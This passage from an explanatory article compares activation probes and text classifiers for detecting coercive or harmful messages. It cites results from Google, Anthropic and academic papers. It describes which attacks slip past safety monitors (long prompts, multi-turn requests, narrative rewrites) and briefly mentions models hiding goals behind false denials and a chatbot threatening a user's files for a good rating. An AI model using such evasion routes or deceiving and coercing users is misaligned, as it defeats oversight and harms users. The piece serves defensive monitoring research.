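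A reading of force could help most here. It would give the second check a reason to dismiss the messages that can't be dismissed on vocabulary alone, and it would need to be applied to only about 1% of traffic. But the second check couldn't recover the 10 coercive messages that the first stage missed. Some of those would probably be indirect threats like "I know where your daughter goes to school", so a reading of force would ideally be part of the first stage too.

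A high AUROC doesn't guarantee the 90% in this example. A probe for falsification in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

Small tests can't establish a low enough false-alarm rate either. For each of three kinds of harm, Tuzhykov saw no false alarms in 115 to 118 harmless English messages, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.2%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

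### Probes and classifiers that read the text

The alternative to a probe is a separate language model that reads the message and classifies it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on conversations where a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with synthetic conversations, then tested them on six other collections.

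The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, similar to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the compute. The largest language models did better. At 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model 55%. On the million messages above, those rates would give 43 or 55 true alarms alongside the same 9,999 false ones. Real traffic may be harder to classify, because the researchers discarded conversations whose stakes were ambiguous.

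According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token to the model's own computation. A separate classifier with a billion parameters needs roughly 2 billion, about 5,000 times as many. This advantage disappears if a platform has to run a large model just to get the hidden states, as it would for messages between two people.

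The best probe also responded to individual words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after McKenzie and colleagues removed "emergency". Training the probes on as few as 32 examples from the new setting improved them considerably, and with enough examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. The language models didn't get the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probes.

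*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's tests of probes for a working product. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers compared simple linear probes with more elaborate ones and with Gemini itself as a classifier. The middle column shows results for the probe they selected for further experiments, which scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score.

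| Mistakes | Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
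| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. These prompts contained around 900,000 tokens, so a 100-token request would make up about 1/9,000 of the average.

The selected probe did better than Gemini on harmless security questions and long prompts. It did worse when a request was spread over several turns or disguised as a narrative, where a reader has to work out the purpose from context. Another version of the probe missed only 23% of the narratives, so probes don't necessarily fail on them. A detector can't ignore fiction, because a user can have a character make a real request, and the chatbot's answer will be just as useful to an attacker.

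The selected probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining probes with text classifiers usually gave better results for a given amount of compute, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

### Probes on live traffic

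Google used these findings when it added probes to public versions of Gemini, but the figures above come from test datasets. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system measured in live use. A linear probe screens all traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both the request and the reply. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It increases computation by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the company's earlier system.

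The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. In a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and about 500 harmless ones would be refused, so the second stage must clear about 99% of what it receives. If a system for detecting coercion also raised about 500 false alarms per million messages and caught 90 of the 100 coercive ones, about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

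That may be optimistic, because harmful content about weapons is in some ways easier to detect. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever writes them, whereas "The photos will be online tomorrow" is harmless from a wedding photographer. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges got through during the month. Anthropic's evidence on this comes from people it recruited to attack the system, who found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

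### Messages from people and from models

When a person writes a message, the model only reads it, so its hidden states hold no evidence of the writer's intention that a good text classifier couldn't also use. The main reasons to use probes on people's messages are therefore that they take less compute than a separate classifier and make different mistakes.

A model's own output is different, because the hidden states are part of the computation that produced it. They can contain information that the text doesn't, such as the hidden goals behind the false denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied. A probe can also act before the model finishes writing. OpenAI runs classifiers on the hidden states of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and these classifiers can stop an unsafe answer partway through. The company acknowledges that its safeguards for Sol can hinder harmless users, and it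 lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Which speech act matters in a model's output depends on who could be harmed. If a chatbot drafts a blackmail letter, it isn't threatening its user, but the letter can still frighten the person who receives it. A detector should flag the letter for its content and likely use, whatever the chatbot's own act was. If a chatbot tells a user "I'll delete your files unless you give me a good rating", the detector needs to determine whether the chatbot is speaking for itself or playing a villain at the user's request. It should also consider whether the chatbot can access the files, because a line of dialogue can become a real threat if the speaker can carry it out.
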